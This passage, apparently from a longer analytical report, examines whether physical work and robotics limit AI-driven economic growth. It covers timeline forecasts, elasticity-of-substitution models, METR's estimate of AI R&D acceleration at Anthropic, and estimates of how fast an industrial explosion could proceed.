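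Brooks's rule is more pessimistic than METR's slowest trend. Another nine of reliability means a tenth as many failures, which is 3.3 doublings. That takes five and a half years at Tesla's 0.6 doublings a year and just over one year at software's three. Brooks based his rule on long experience of building robots, not a dataset, and much of that experience predates models that learn from hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings. But the rule fits Waymo, which took about ten years to go from carrying one blind passenger to running a large commercial service.

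### The dispute about diffusion

Slow deployment is central to the view that AI is a "normal technology", which Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor set out in 2025. They argue that better AI methods affect the economy only as people build products from them and reorganize their work around those products. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan calls this reorganization the last and slowest of four phases. He expects it to take decades and thinks it has hardly started even among programmers, who adopted AI agents early.

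Narayanan and Kapoor used self-driving cars to explain why progress in physical work should be even slower. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the software further. AlphaZero went through a similar loop in a few hours by playing against itself, but the cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round of driving could expand on the one before.

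*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. The group thinks the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the most cautious. For example, hospitals were slow to install AI that predicts sepsis, but a study found that 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Most didn't have to wait for their hospital to buy anything.

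This is good evidence that people adopt a digital tool quickly when it is cheap and useful. It is much weaker evidence about robots, because a plumber can't start using one by opening a browser, as a doctor can with ChatGPT. The AI Futures Project concedes that industry faces more barriers, especially where companies have to build robots and refit factories. It thinks these barriers can be overcome, partly because AI would help with the engineering and the paperwork.

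Its reply about learning speed is stronger. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours, so nothing about driving requires two decades. The group expects AI to need less data as it improves. A teenager's 20 hours come after 16 years of seeing and moving, but robots can get a head start too, and Generalist's robots have already learned repetitive jobs from about an hour of robot data. If that carries over to harder work, capability could arrive much sooner than the history of self-driving cars suggests, though someone would still have to build the robots.

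Brooks argues that reshaping the world economy takes more than 50 years of continuous use on a large scale. His examples include electricity in homes, air travel and shipping containers. A technology can transform one occupation long before that, so his 50 years shouldn't be added to a forecast about taxi drivers or warehouse workers.

### What published forecasts leave out

Many forecasts of "human-level" AI exclude most physical work by definition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the milestone is a commercial AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every "primarily non-physical occupation", on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in it, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median forecast for reaching this milestone is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an outstanding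 record of predicting events.

These dates also assume that the milestone arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. On that assumption, experts gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Someone who held exactly these views would give it a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and a 50% chance by about 2057.

Other well-known forecasts have a similar scope. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects AI to surpass the best experts at all cognitive work done on a computer in three to four years, according to 张 in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*. The forecasting company FutureSearch tracks researchers' predictions for the automation of "most purely cognitive labor". In the same discussion as Schulman, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra suggested that an intelligence explosion might not happen by 2036 if AI does brilliantly on every benchmark but never quite crosses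 the gap between simulation and reality.

Erdil's forecasts are hard to compare because they may cover different kinds of work. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years, or roughly 2045, for the full automation of remote work, and a 30% chance of it within ten. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he meant "literally everything" a person can do remotely. In November 2026, Patel (2026) reported Erdil's median for "full automation" as 2040 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, but did not define the term. If it still means remote work, Erdil's date is now about five years earlier, but his view has changed far more if it also includes physical jobs such as plumbing and surgery.

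His 2025 estimate used two calculations about digital work and no evidence about robots. He put the world's wages for remote work at about $20 trillion a year and asked when the revenue of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, would reach that level. If the trend continued, it would take seven to eight years, but he expected growth to slow. He also estimated that in 20 years, spending $10 trillion a year on data centres would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains. By figures he cites, jobs that people can do from home account for only 46% of US wages.

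Fewer forecasters have given dates for milestones that clearly require physical work. Cotra and Lee discuss AI that could survive without people, which would mean running its own mines, power stations and chip factories. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee's median is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance in the next 20 and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. Holson estimates that home robots, a much easier milestone, will take at least six years.

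| Forecaster | Milestone | Includes physical work? | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulman | beating top experts at all cognitive work on a computer | no | 3 to 4 years |
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | beating 90% of professionals in non-physical occupations | no | 2050 |
| Erdil, 2025 | automation of all remote work | no | about 2045 |
| Erdil, 2026 | "full automation" | unclear | 2040 |
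| Holson | home robots | yes | at least 6 years |
| Cotra | AI that can sustain itself | yes | within 10 years, more likely than not |
| Lee | AI that can sustain itself | yes | 50 years |

The table can't show how much time physical work adds, because different people made the forecasts. Cotra, for example, expects self-sustaining AI, robots included, before the institute's experts expect AI to master office work. It is more useful to compare how long each person expects robots to lag behind AI that can do office work. Lee thinks AI could direct a whole society through people wearing earpieces a decade or more before robots could do all the physical work affordably. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, as early as 2027. According to Rodriguez, Kokotajlo thinks it would then build a robot economy within months,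 partly by converting car factories. Patel defends his own forecast of superintelligence by 2030 in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), but unless he also estimates the lag, that forecast gives little indication of when AI could do a plumber's work.

Forecasts about robots can also leave out the hard part. In Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning*, forecasters put a 74% chance on such a robot learning new tasks from video and selling for under $20,000. 1X already takes orders for NEO at $20,000, and Skild AI's robots already learn from video. The question is about price and how the robot learns, so it could resolve yes even if the robot can't do a day's housework. Erdil's prediction for 2027 is easier to check against useful work because it is about robots doing simple physical tasks, such as folding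 laundry, at roughly human speed.

### Making a forecast about physical work

A forecaster should first specify what physical change would count as success. For example, people can check whether a robot repairs a leaking pipe in a house it has never seen, without help, in 99% of attempts. "Human-level AI" is too vague to check unless it is defined clearly enough to show whether it includes this repair. The forecaster should also predict separately when a robot will first manage the repair and when robots will do half of all such repairs.

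A forecast should use a trend from the same kind of work it is forecasting. For robotaxis, a forecaster can use miles between failures and fleet growth. For packing boxes in a warehouse, companies have recent success rates from commercial sites. Nobody has published a trend for plumbing. METR's time horizon for software tasks and Tesla's disengagement data can only suggest how wide the range of a plumbing forecast should be, and can't replace the missing trend.

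Suppose the forecaster guesses that plumbing needs 6.6 doublings, and gives an 80% chance that the rate is between 0.6 and 3 doublings a year. The middle estimate on a logarithmic scale is then 4.9 years, with a range from 2.2 to 11. But the number of doublings is also a guess. If its 80% range is 3.3 to 13.2, and the two uncertainties are independent, the overall range widens to between 1.7 and 14 years, while the middle estimate stays the same.

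Better measurements would narrow that range. Cotra wants to see graphs of how fast robot hands are improving and how many humanoids manufacturers build. Lee would watch how much humanoids cost and how easily owners can repair them. He would treat a rapid increase in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, as a sign that his 50-year timeline is too long, because people could redesign other machines with bigger knobs to suit the robots' clumsy hands.

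## Economic output when only digital work is automated

The fourth premise of the materialist objection is that large economic effects depend on physical tasks. To test it, suppose that AI can do all digital work while people still do all the physical work. How much more the economy could then produce depends on how much of today's work is digital and how well extra digital work can make up for a shortage of physical work.

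### How much work is digital

Most estimates start from *How many jobs can be done at home*, a study by Dingel and Neiman from early in the Covid-19 pandemic (2020). They used surveys of American workers to rule out jobs that involve, for example, working outdoors every day or operating vehicles, and concluded that 37% of US jobs could plausibly be done entirely from home. These jobs pay better than average, so they account for 46% of wages. The estimate is an upper bound, because it ignores many things that make working from home difficult but not impossible. EIG, a policy research group, estimated in 2024 that people actually work from home on about 28% of paid workdays.

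These figures measure how much work people can do from home, which is different from how much AI can do. Dingel and Neiman's method counts 98% of teachers as able to work from home, and many did so during the pandemic, but that doesn't mean an AI could teach a class of eight-year-olds. AI also fails at most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, all of which are remote work. Conversely, Waymo has automated taxi driving, which isn't counted as work people can do from home.

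In Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* (2025), Matthew Barnett looked at individual tasks instead of whole jobs. He had GPT-4o label every task in a US government database of occupations, and it classed about 34% as remote. Only 13% of occupations had all five of their top tasks classed as remote. Most workers with digital tasks therefore also have tasks they must do in person, so automating the digital ones would change their jobs without eliminating them.

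### The production function

Economists describe how inputs combine into output with a *production function*. The standard one for this question is

Y = [a·C^ρ + (1 − a)·P^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Y is output, C is the amount of digital work and P is the amount of physical work. All three start at 1, and *a* is digital work's starting share of income. The important number is σ, the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily firms can replace one kind of work with the other. If digital work becomes 10% cheaper relative to physical work, firms raise their ratio of digital to physical work by about 5% when σ is 0.5 and about 20% when σ is 2.

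The elasticity of substitution between digital and physical work, σ, is low for a building firm, which still needs bricklayers even if its architectural drawings are free, and higher for a company that can replace a sales trip with a video call.

If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and C^ρ shrinks towards zero as C grows. With unlimited digital work, only the physical term is left:

Y = (1 − a)^(1/ρ) · P.

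Take *a* as 0.4, which lies between Dingel and Neiman's shares of jobs and wages. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and output can rise to at most 1/0.6, or 1.67 times its starting level. If σ is 0.8, then ρ is −0.25 and the ceiling is 0.6^(−4), or 7.7 times. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. The table shows how output responds to different amounts of digital work, with physical work unchanged:

| σ | 10 times the digital work | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
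|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 4.9 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 16 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 3.5 | 176 | no ceiling |

When σ is 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law for research projects, with physical work in place of waiting time. Most of the gain then comes from the first tenfold increase in digital work, and better AI adds almost nothing after that. At higher values of σ, the economy needs very large amounts of digital work to get the full benefit. When σ is 1, output has no ceiling, but a thousand times as much digital work raises it only 16-fold.

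A ceiling of 1.67 would still allow a large change. If the economy reached it in ten years, AI would add about 5 percentage points to annual growth, which is normally about 2% in the US. But an economy growing at 30% a year, a common definition of *explosive growth*, would hit that ceiling in less than two years.

### How easily digital work replaces physical work

Barnett thinks σ is probably far above 1, mainly because of evidence from the pandemic. About a third of US workers moved their work home, yet economic output fell by only 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and much of that fall came from people who stopped working altogether. His optimistic case assumes a σ of 10, and output grows more than tenfold if AI multiplies the remote workforce by 100 to 1,000. In his pessimistic case, σ is 0.5 and output roughly doubles.

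The pandemic is weak evidence for a high σ. Accountants who began working from home were still doing accounting, so their move shows that accounting doesn't require an office, but not that more accounting can replace bricklaying. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* adds that the tasks that moved online were the ones best suited to it, and that government spending supported output at the time.

Barnett acknowledges another explanation, which is that a lot more work could have been done remotely all along. He argues that his conclusion would still hold, because AI could then take over more of the economy. But with a σ of 0.5, and with half of the displaced workers moving to physical jobs as he assumes, output grows tenfold only if about 75% of all work is digital.

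He also looked at how easily firms replace unskilled workers with skilled ones. Most of the 682 estimates of σ in a review of that research are between 1 and 3, but the true value may be closer to 4 because studies with low estimates were more likely to be published. Skilled and digital work overlap only partly, however. Surgeons, for example, are highly skilled but work with their hands.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, reach the opposite conclusion from Barnett. They call tasks *weak links* when a shortage of any one limits total output, and they assume a σ of 0.3. They base this on research into how easily machines replace workers. One review found an average of 0.3, and other recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper bounds, because firms can respond to cheaper machines by automating more tasks, which makes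 replacement look easier than it is for a fixed set of tasks.

Their other evidence is the income that businesses earn from computers. When something becomes cheaper, its share of spending rises if σ is above 1, as with textiles during the Industrial Revolution, and falls if σ is below 1, as with food. Since 2000, computing power has become vastly cheaper, and the share of business income earned from computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. This evidence is useful because the price change was extreme, though computers don't do everything that digital workers do.

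Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work makes up a third of the economy. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3, they calculate that unlimited automation of all cognitive work would raise output by less than 20%. Unlimited automation of software, about 2% of the economy, would raise it by less than 1%. AI can therefore write most of a laboratory's code without raising national output much.

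None of this research observed a thousandfold increase in digital work, and σ may change as digital work grows that much. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* illustrates this with an economy of two firms, one of accountants and one of bricklayers. Customers switch easily between the two, but neither firm can easily replace its in-person staff with remote staff. At first, customers respond to cheap remote work by buying more accounting, and σ for the whole economy is about 10. As remote work gets cheaper still, both firms spend a growing share of their budgets on in-person staff, and σ falls below 1. In one version, output stops growing at 2.3 times its starting level. In another, σ starts slightly lower but output rises 50-fold, so measuring σ today would not show which outcome to expect.

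Uncertainty about σ affects the ceiling far more than uncertainty about how much work is digital. With σ at 0.5, raising *a* from 0.34 to 0.62 raises the ceiling only from 1.5 to 2.6. But *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for σ between machines and workers. With *a* at 0.4, the ceiling rises from 1.5 to about 30 across that range.

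### Getting more physical work done

The ceiling is proportional to P, so anything that increases the amount of physical work raises it by the same percentage. One source of extra physical work is the people whose digital jobs AI has taken. If they all moved to physical jobs and were as productive as the people already there, P would rise from 0.6 of the workforce to all of it. Erdil and Besiroglu build this into their model, and the ceilings become much higher:

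| Displaced workers who move | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 1.7 | 7.7 |
| Half | 1.7 | 2.2 | 10 |
| All | 2.1 | 2.8 | 13 |

In practice, workers are slow to leave cognitive occupations. Korinek, Jones and colleagues found in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026) that, among unemployed people from cognitive occupations who found work, only 19% took a job outside those occupations. If AI replaced many office workers at once, wages in construction and care would rise, which should persuade more people to switch, but they would still need to retrain, for example from software engineer to electrician.

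AI could also make physical workers more productive. It could guide an inexperienced person through a repair by earpiece, as Lee imagines, and companies could redesign parts so they take less dexterity to fit. If such changes made each physical worker 25% more productive, the ceiling would rise by 25% whatever σ is. That would be a large gain for most trades, but much too small to produce explosive growth.

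Robots could raise output further without matching a skilled person. They could take over the easier half of physical work, such as moving boxes and cleaning floors, while people keep the harder half. If robots did ten times as much of the easy work as people do now, and AI did unlimited digital work, output would triple at a σ of 0.5, even if nobody changed jobs. Without the robots, it would rise by two-thirds. An objector might reply that this would take a lot of robots. The easier half would be about 30% of a US workforce of 165 million, so doing ten times as much of it would require the equivalent of nearly 450 million extra workers. Manufacturers were shipping only about 66,000 humanoids a year in late 2026.

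Good-enough robots weaken the impossibility version of the objection, since the economy can grow a great deal before any machine can do plumbing well. But they support the lag version, because the gain arrives only as fast as factories can build the robots.

### A one-time rise or faster growth

A ceiling limits the *level* of output, so growth can be very fast until output nears the ceiling and then slow down. Jones and Tonetti describe an economy in which machines do 95% of tasks almost for free and people do the remaining 5% forever. At a σ of 0.5, output eventually becomes 20 times as large, but after that it grows only as fast as people get better at their tasks.

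Jones and Tonetti estimate that most past growth came from extending machines to new tasks. If American businesses had kept improving their machines since 1950 but had never used them for new tasks, they would have lost 87% of their actual productivity growth. This supports the objector's fourth premise, because it suggests that ever better AI for digital work eventually stops helping unless machines spread to other work. However, the estimate is fragile because it relies on ChatGPT's answers about how many tasks had been automated and when. If the true pace of automation was half as fast, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

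Their examples of weak links include rewiring an old building, but also running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate business deal. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds deciding which hypothesis to test. So an economist can expect slow growth because of weak links without thinking that physical work is the main obstacle.

In Jones and Tonetti's projections, growth depends on how fast automation spreads. If automation follows past patterns, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did, growth explodes around 2060. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that even the fast scenario is too slow. It forecasts growth of 30% or more in 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because it predicts earlier automation. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI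 optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) argued that once AI can do all economically valuable work, computing power will take over every task that limits growth. In his model, wages fall or rise to the cost of the computing that could replace a worker, and labour's share of income shrinks to zero. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) changes one assumption to reflect Moravec's paradox, so that physical tasks need far more computing than cognitive ones, or can't be automated at all. People then keep a fixed share of income for as long as they do the physical work.

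Bara's model has more to do with who gets the income than with how fast the economy grows. It sets σ to 1, so physical work never puts a ceiling on output. If cognitive and physical work each have a weight of one half and computing grows by 20% a year, output grows by 10% a year even while people still do all the physical work. To argue for slow growth, an objector has to show that σ is below 1, and the paradox doesn't help show this.

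Bara also works through an example in which physical work becomes automatable after about 92 years. This figure seems to result from a mix-up of units. The paper's introduction puts the world's AI computing capacity at 10^22 operations per second, but the example uses the same number per year. A year has about 32 million seconds, and correcting the units reduces the 92 years to about 6. However, the example covers only 500,000 workers. For the whole US workforce, the corrected figure is about 35 years. All these estimates assume that robots are held back mainly by a lack of computing power, but the evidence from robotics points at least as much to a lack of data and capable hands.

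### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu see about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. Their main argument is a feedback loop in which more output pays for more AI workers, machines and research, which raise output further. Growth speeds up if doubling everything that money can expand, including the stock of ideas, more than doubles output. Using a standard estimate of how much harder new ideas are getting to find, they calculate that this happens if inputs that money can expand account for more than 68% of production.

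The argument assumes AI that can replace workers across most or all tasks, so it doesn't directly cover an economy that has automated only digital work. A rough calculation suggests that such an economy would be a borderline case. If 40% of income goes to machines and buildings and the rest to wages, and digital work accounts for 46% of wages, then the inputs that money can expand receive 0.40 + 0.46 × 0.60, or about 68% of income. This applies if σ is 1. If σ is lower, physical workers' share of income rises as AI gets cheaper, and the loop fails until machines can do physical work too.

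A simpler version of their argument leaves research out and asks only how cheaply companies can add AI workers. Growth exceeds 30% a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000,

where *c* is the cost of an AI system that does one person's work and *s* is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They estimated *c* at $15,000, which requires a saving rate of 20%, about normal for a rich country. But that figure pays only for computing. They mention that an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding costs about $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, the required saving rate would be 83%. At $20,000, the price of 1X's NEO, it would be 36%, if a robot that cheap could do a person's work. Many AI workers wouldn't need a body at all, so the true figure would be lower, but the price of robots could still decide whether this version of the argument works.

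Erdil and Besiroglu also examine nine objections to explosive growth, and complain mainly that the people who raise them rarely give numbers. An objector may say that land or energy will run out without calculating how much growth could happen first. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, because the incentives to get around it would be huge. England banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers defeated both bans until the government gave up in the 1840s. The complaint about missing numbers also applies to the materialist objection, because physical work could be a bottleneck in an economy that grows by a fifth or by a factor of 30, depending on σ.

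### Output so far

Korinek and colleagues, who include Jones, worked out what AI could do to the US economy by 2030 if it automates only cognitive work. Their cognitive occupations are broader than Dingel and Neiman's remote jobs and employ 62% of workers. They set σ at 0.5, ruled out rapid progress in robotics, and described three scenarios without saying how likely each one is:

| Scenario | Share of all tasks AI does in 2030 | Output compared with no AI | Growth in 2030 |
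|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% higher | 2.4% |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% higher | 5.4% |
| Extreme | 30% | 32% higher | 15.4% |

In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, while wages for physical and other non-cognitive jobs are 34% higher than they would be without AI because that work has become scarce. So even with a low σ and no new robots, an economy can for a few years grow faster than any rich country has, partly because the scenario starts far below its ceiling.

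The extreme scenario may still understate the need for physical work. It includes 56% more capital than an economy without AI, and people would have to build the extra data centres and power stations in about three and a half years. The model assumes that investors supply more capital when returns rise, but it doesn't account for a possible shortage of construction workers. In the model, AI adds less than 1% to workers' productivity by speeding up research, partly because research still depends on physical tasks. The economists regard that figure as a lower bound.

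Economic statistics show little effect so far. Korinek and colleagues describe AI's impact on the labour market as relatively muted, even though its use has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that one in five US workers now gives AI tasks that they used to hand to another person. It also estimates that official figures understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points, because they miss most of the income that Nvidia generates in the United States. However, this income comes from selling AI chips, so it is a poor measure of how much work the chips do.

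AI still does too little work for physical bottlenecks to show, so the small effect is not evidence that they are already holding it back. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could help with 14% of the economy's tasks and that people used it for a tenth of those, or 1.4% of all tasks. With savings of roughly a quarter to a third on each task, their formula implies a total productivity gain of 0.3 to 0.4%. When AI does such a small share of the work, the gain is nearly the same whether σ is 0.5 or 10. The two values produce very different economies only once digital work has become abundant.

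## Takeoff: what can accelerate without robots and what cannot

Forecasts of a takeoff often combine two processes that could happen separately. In a *software intelligence explosion*, AI systems improve AI software, and the better software speeds up the next round of improvement, without new physical equipment. In an *industrial explosion*, AI and robots build factories that make more robots and more factories, so physical production accelerates. The materialist objection has little force against a software explosion, because AI research is mostly digital, but it applies directly to an industrial explosion, which needs machines that can do physical work.

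The economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek find that machines able to produce copies of themselves would raise economic growth dramatically. Automating research and development would speed up this transformation but might not cause it alone. So even if a software explosion happens, its largest economic effects may not come until robots are available.

### METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic

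From August to October 2026, METR staff studied internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

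The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best scores on a similar index had already accelerated by 90% in April 2024.

The estimate depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR also warned that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define and grade.

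Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was confident that growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain the acceleration. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that includes them:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

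If the computing power available for research stays the same, research labour, whether human or AI, has to rise 3.5-fold to double the rate of progress. If computing power rises in proportion to labour, each only has to double. Tadepalli reasons that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its research computing as AI made its researchers more productive, and puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. On this account, a good part of the apparent software acceleration came from having more chips.

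Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, instead infers from the same dependence on chips that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than it speeds up overall progress. A model's abilities depend on both its algorithms and the computing power used to train it, so if only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour, so she calculates that AI must be speeding up researchers by roughly the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because researchers use up the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

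If Cotra is right, making researchers ten times faster only doubled the rate of progress. As in the speed-up formula for research projects, the parts of the process that AI hasn't accelerated limit the overall rate. METR nevertheless found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's analysis of particular bottlenecks was redacted.

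### Chips, power and data centres

A software explosion could start with the chips that companies already own. By Tadepalli's formula, a hundred times as much research labour with the same chips would make software progress about 13 times as fast. But the formula assumes that chips and labour can replace each other as easily with that much labour as they can now. If they can't, progress levels off, as output does in the production function when physical work is scarce. Nobody has observed a hundredfold increase, so we can't tell from METR's finding for the next year what would happen later.

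AI companies have also been buying more chips every year. The essay *METR Time Horizons* describes a common view at AI laboratories that this buying explains much of AI's progress and can't continue at its current pace for more than a few years. Better software would then have to make up for slower growth in computing power, unless factories and power stations expand much faster than today.

In *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates how much equipment digital workers need. Binder puts the cost of a server with eight AI chips at about $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and its power use at about 12 kilowatts. By one estimate of the brain's computing power, such a server could do the work of about 130 people. Matching the US workforce of 165 million would then take about 1.3 million servers, $540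 billion and 15 gigawatts of electricity. Plausible estimates of the brain's computing power span four orders of magnitude, so the cost could be far higher or lower.

Binder's figures suggest that companies could run a very large number of digital workers without any new kind of machine. People already know how to build data centres, but construction crews and chip factories limit how quickly they can do it. A reader of Binder's post thought the most advanced chips could become the main bottleneck, because their supply chain is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chip factories are a small share of the physical capital an automated economy needs, so investors could build more of them to compensate for the delays. This reply is more convincing for an economy that has already automated its factories than for one that still has to train people to build them.

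### Forethought's three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research group presents as a rough note, divides an industrial explosion into three stages:

| Stage | Who or what does the physical work | Estimated speed | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | people, following instructions from AI | a one-time rise of about 10 times | productivity gaps between workers and between firms |
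| Fully autonomous robot factories | robots and other machines | doubling in about a year at first | the cost and output of factories and robots |
| Nanotechnology | microscopic machines that build larger structures | doubling in days or weeks | the breeding rates of small animals |

Forethought expects this explosion to start after the software explosion and to move more slowly. A company can run millions of copies of an AI model soon after training it, but would need years to produce millions of robots. Robot technology also improves more slowly than AI algorithms. Forethought guesses that its efficiency doubles every one to four years, while the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less.

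The AI-directed labour stage avoids part of the objection because it needs no capable robots. AI could watch workers through cameras, advise them as they work, and coordinate large projects. Forethought estimates that better direction would double what workers produce, better management would triple what firms produce, and office workers switching to manual jobs would double the workforce. Together, these would increase output by a factor of 12, which Forethought rounds to 10.

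That estimate is probably too high. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average partly because they have better workers, so multiplying the gain from better firms by the gain from better workers counts some of the improvement twice. The best firms may also own better machines, which advice from an AI can't supply. If 40% of work is digital and everyone who does it moves to physical work, the physical workforce grows by two-thirds rather than doubling. With that correction, and without the gain from better firms, the total falls from a factor of about 10 to 3.3. This would still be an enormous change, but it would happen only once, because people can't be copied like software.

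### How a factory's cost gives a doubling time

Once machines do all the work in a factory, its output can go towards building another one. At a constant pace, a factory with physical capital worth K that adds value V each year takes K/V years to produce the value of another factory. For example, a $1 billion factory that adds $500 million a year takes two years.

Forethought applies this to US manufacturing, which added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note mistakenly has billions, which doesn't affect the ratio.) Dividing capital by value added gives 2.1 years. Forethought shortens this to about a year or less because robots can work through the night and AI might manage factories better than people.

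The simple ratio ignores some things that matter. New factories can start producing before the whole stock has doubled, which speeds up growth. Machines also wear out, and people consume part of what factories make. If s is the share of output that goes into new capital and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year, the growth rate is

g = s(V/K) − δ,

and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ g. With the US figures, full reinvestment and no wear, production doubles in 1.4 years. If 10% of capital wears out each year and owners reinvest only half of the output, it takes 4.9 years. Forecasts of an industrial explosion therefore depend heavily on how much people consume, whatever robots can do.

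Forethought's other calculation starts with the price of a robot. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and matches the most productive workers would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot and wages of $30 an hour, and gets a payback time of six weeks.

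Payback is much faster than doubling because a robot's earnings don't instantly become another robot. Someone also has to build the factory, the machine tools and the power supply. The price of labour would fall as robots became common, so later robots would earn less. Forethought lengthens its estimate to between one and two years to account for the cost of building new factories quickly. It then shortens the estimate because AI would replace the people who plan and manage the work.

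*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates how fast a fully automated economy could grow if it reinvested all its output. The calculation covers the whole supply chain, using 2017 US input-output tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from every other industry. With 2017 production methods, the economy would double about once a year. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* adds construction delays for each industry and still gets about a year. If people consumed half of the output, doubling would take 20 months.

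These growth rates are for an economy that already consists largely of automated factories. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, as investors outbid other buyers for machines and construction workers.

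Binder also considers what happens if AI can't do one task in 20. People who had done the other tasks could move to that one, so output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This is a good reply to the objection that a few jobs will always need a person, but it doesn't help if robots fail at a large share of physical work, as they did in 2026. If people still had to do half the work, output could only double before labour ran short.

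The person who reposted the podcast interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum liked Binder's work but thought it showed only that an industrial explosion is possible and gave little indication of how likely it is. Binder partly agrees, since he accepts in his first post that full automation might never happen. An objector can accept all of his arithmetic and still reject the assumption that robots will be able to do the work.

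### Why growth might speed up, and the comparison with flies

Robots should get cheaper as factories make more of them. Forethought estimates, based on other industries, that the number of robots will double one to five times before their growth rate doubles, with three doublings as its middle case.

In the middle case, if the first doubling takes a year, the next takes about 10 months, and each later one is shorter by the same proportion. Going from 100,000 humanoids to the 10^14 that Forethought thinks sunlight could power requires about 30 doublings. These would take 30 years at a constant pace but 4.8 years at this accelerating one, and the last would take about 11 hours. If the doubling time instead halves every five doublings, the total is 7.6 years.

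These numbers show how strongly the forecast depends on the trend in costs. Forethought warns that if some other kind of equipment, such as factories or infrastructure, gets cheaper more slowly, it could hold back the rest. A forecaster would need evidence that steel mills and chip factories can speed up as much as robot assembly does.

Forethought uses biology to estimate the highest possible speed. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Both animals have brains, so matter can form complicated, mobile, self-copying machines at that pace.

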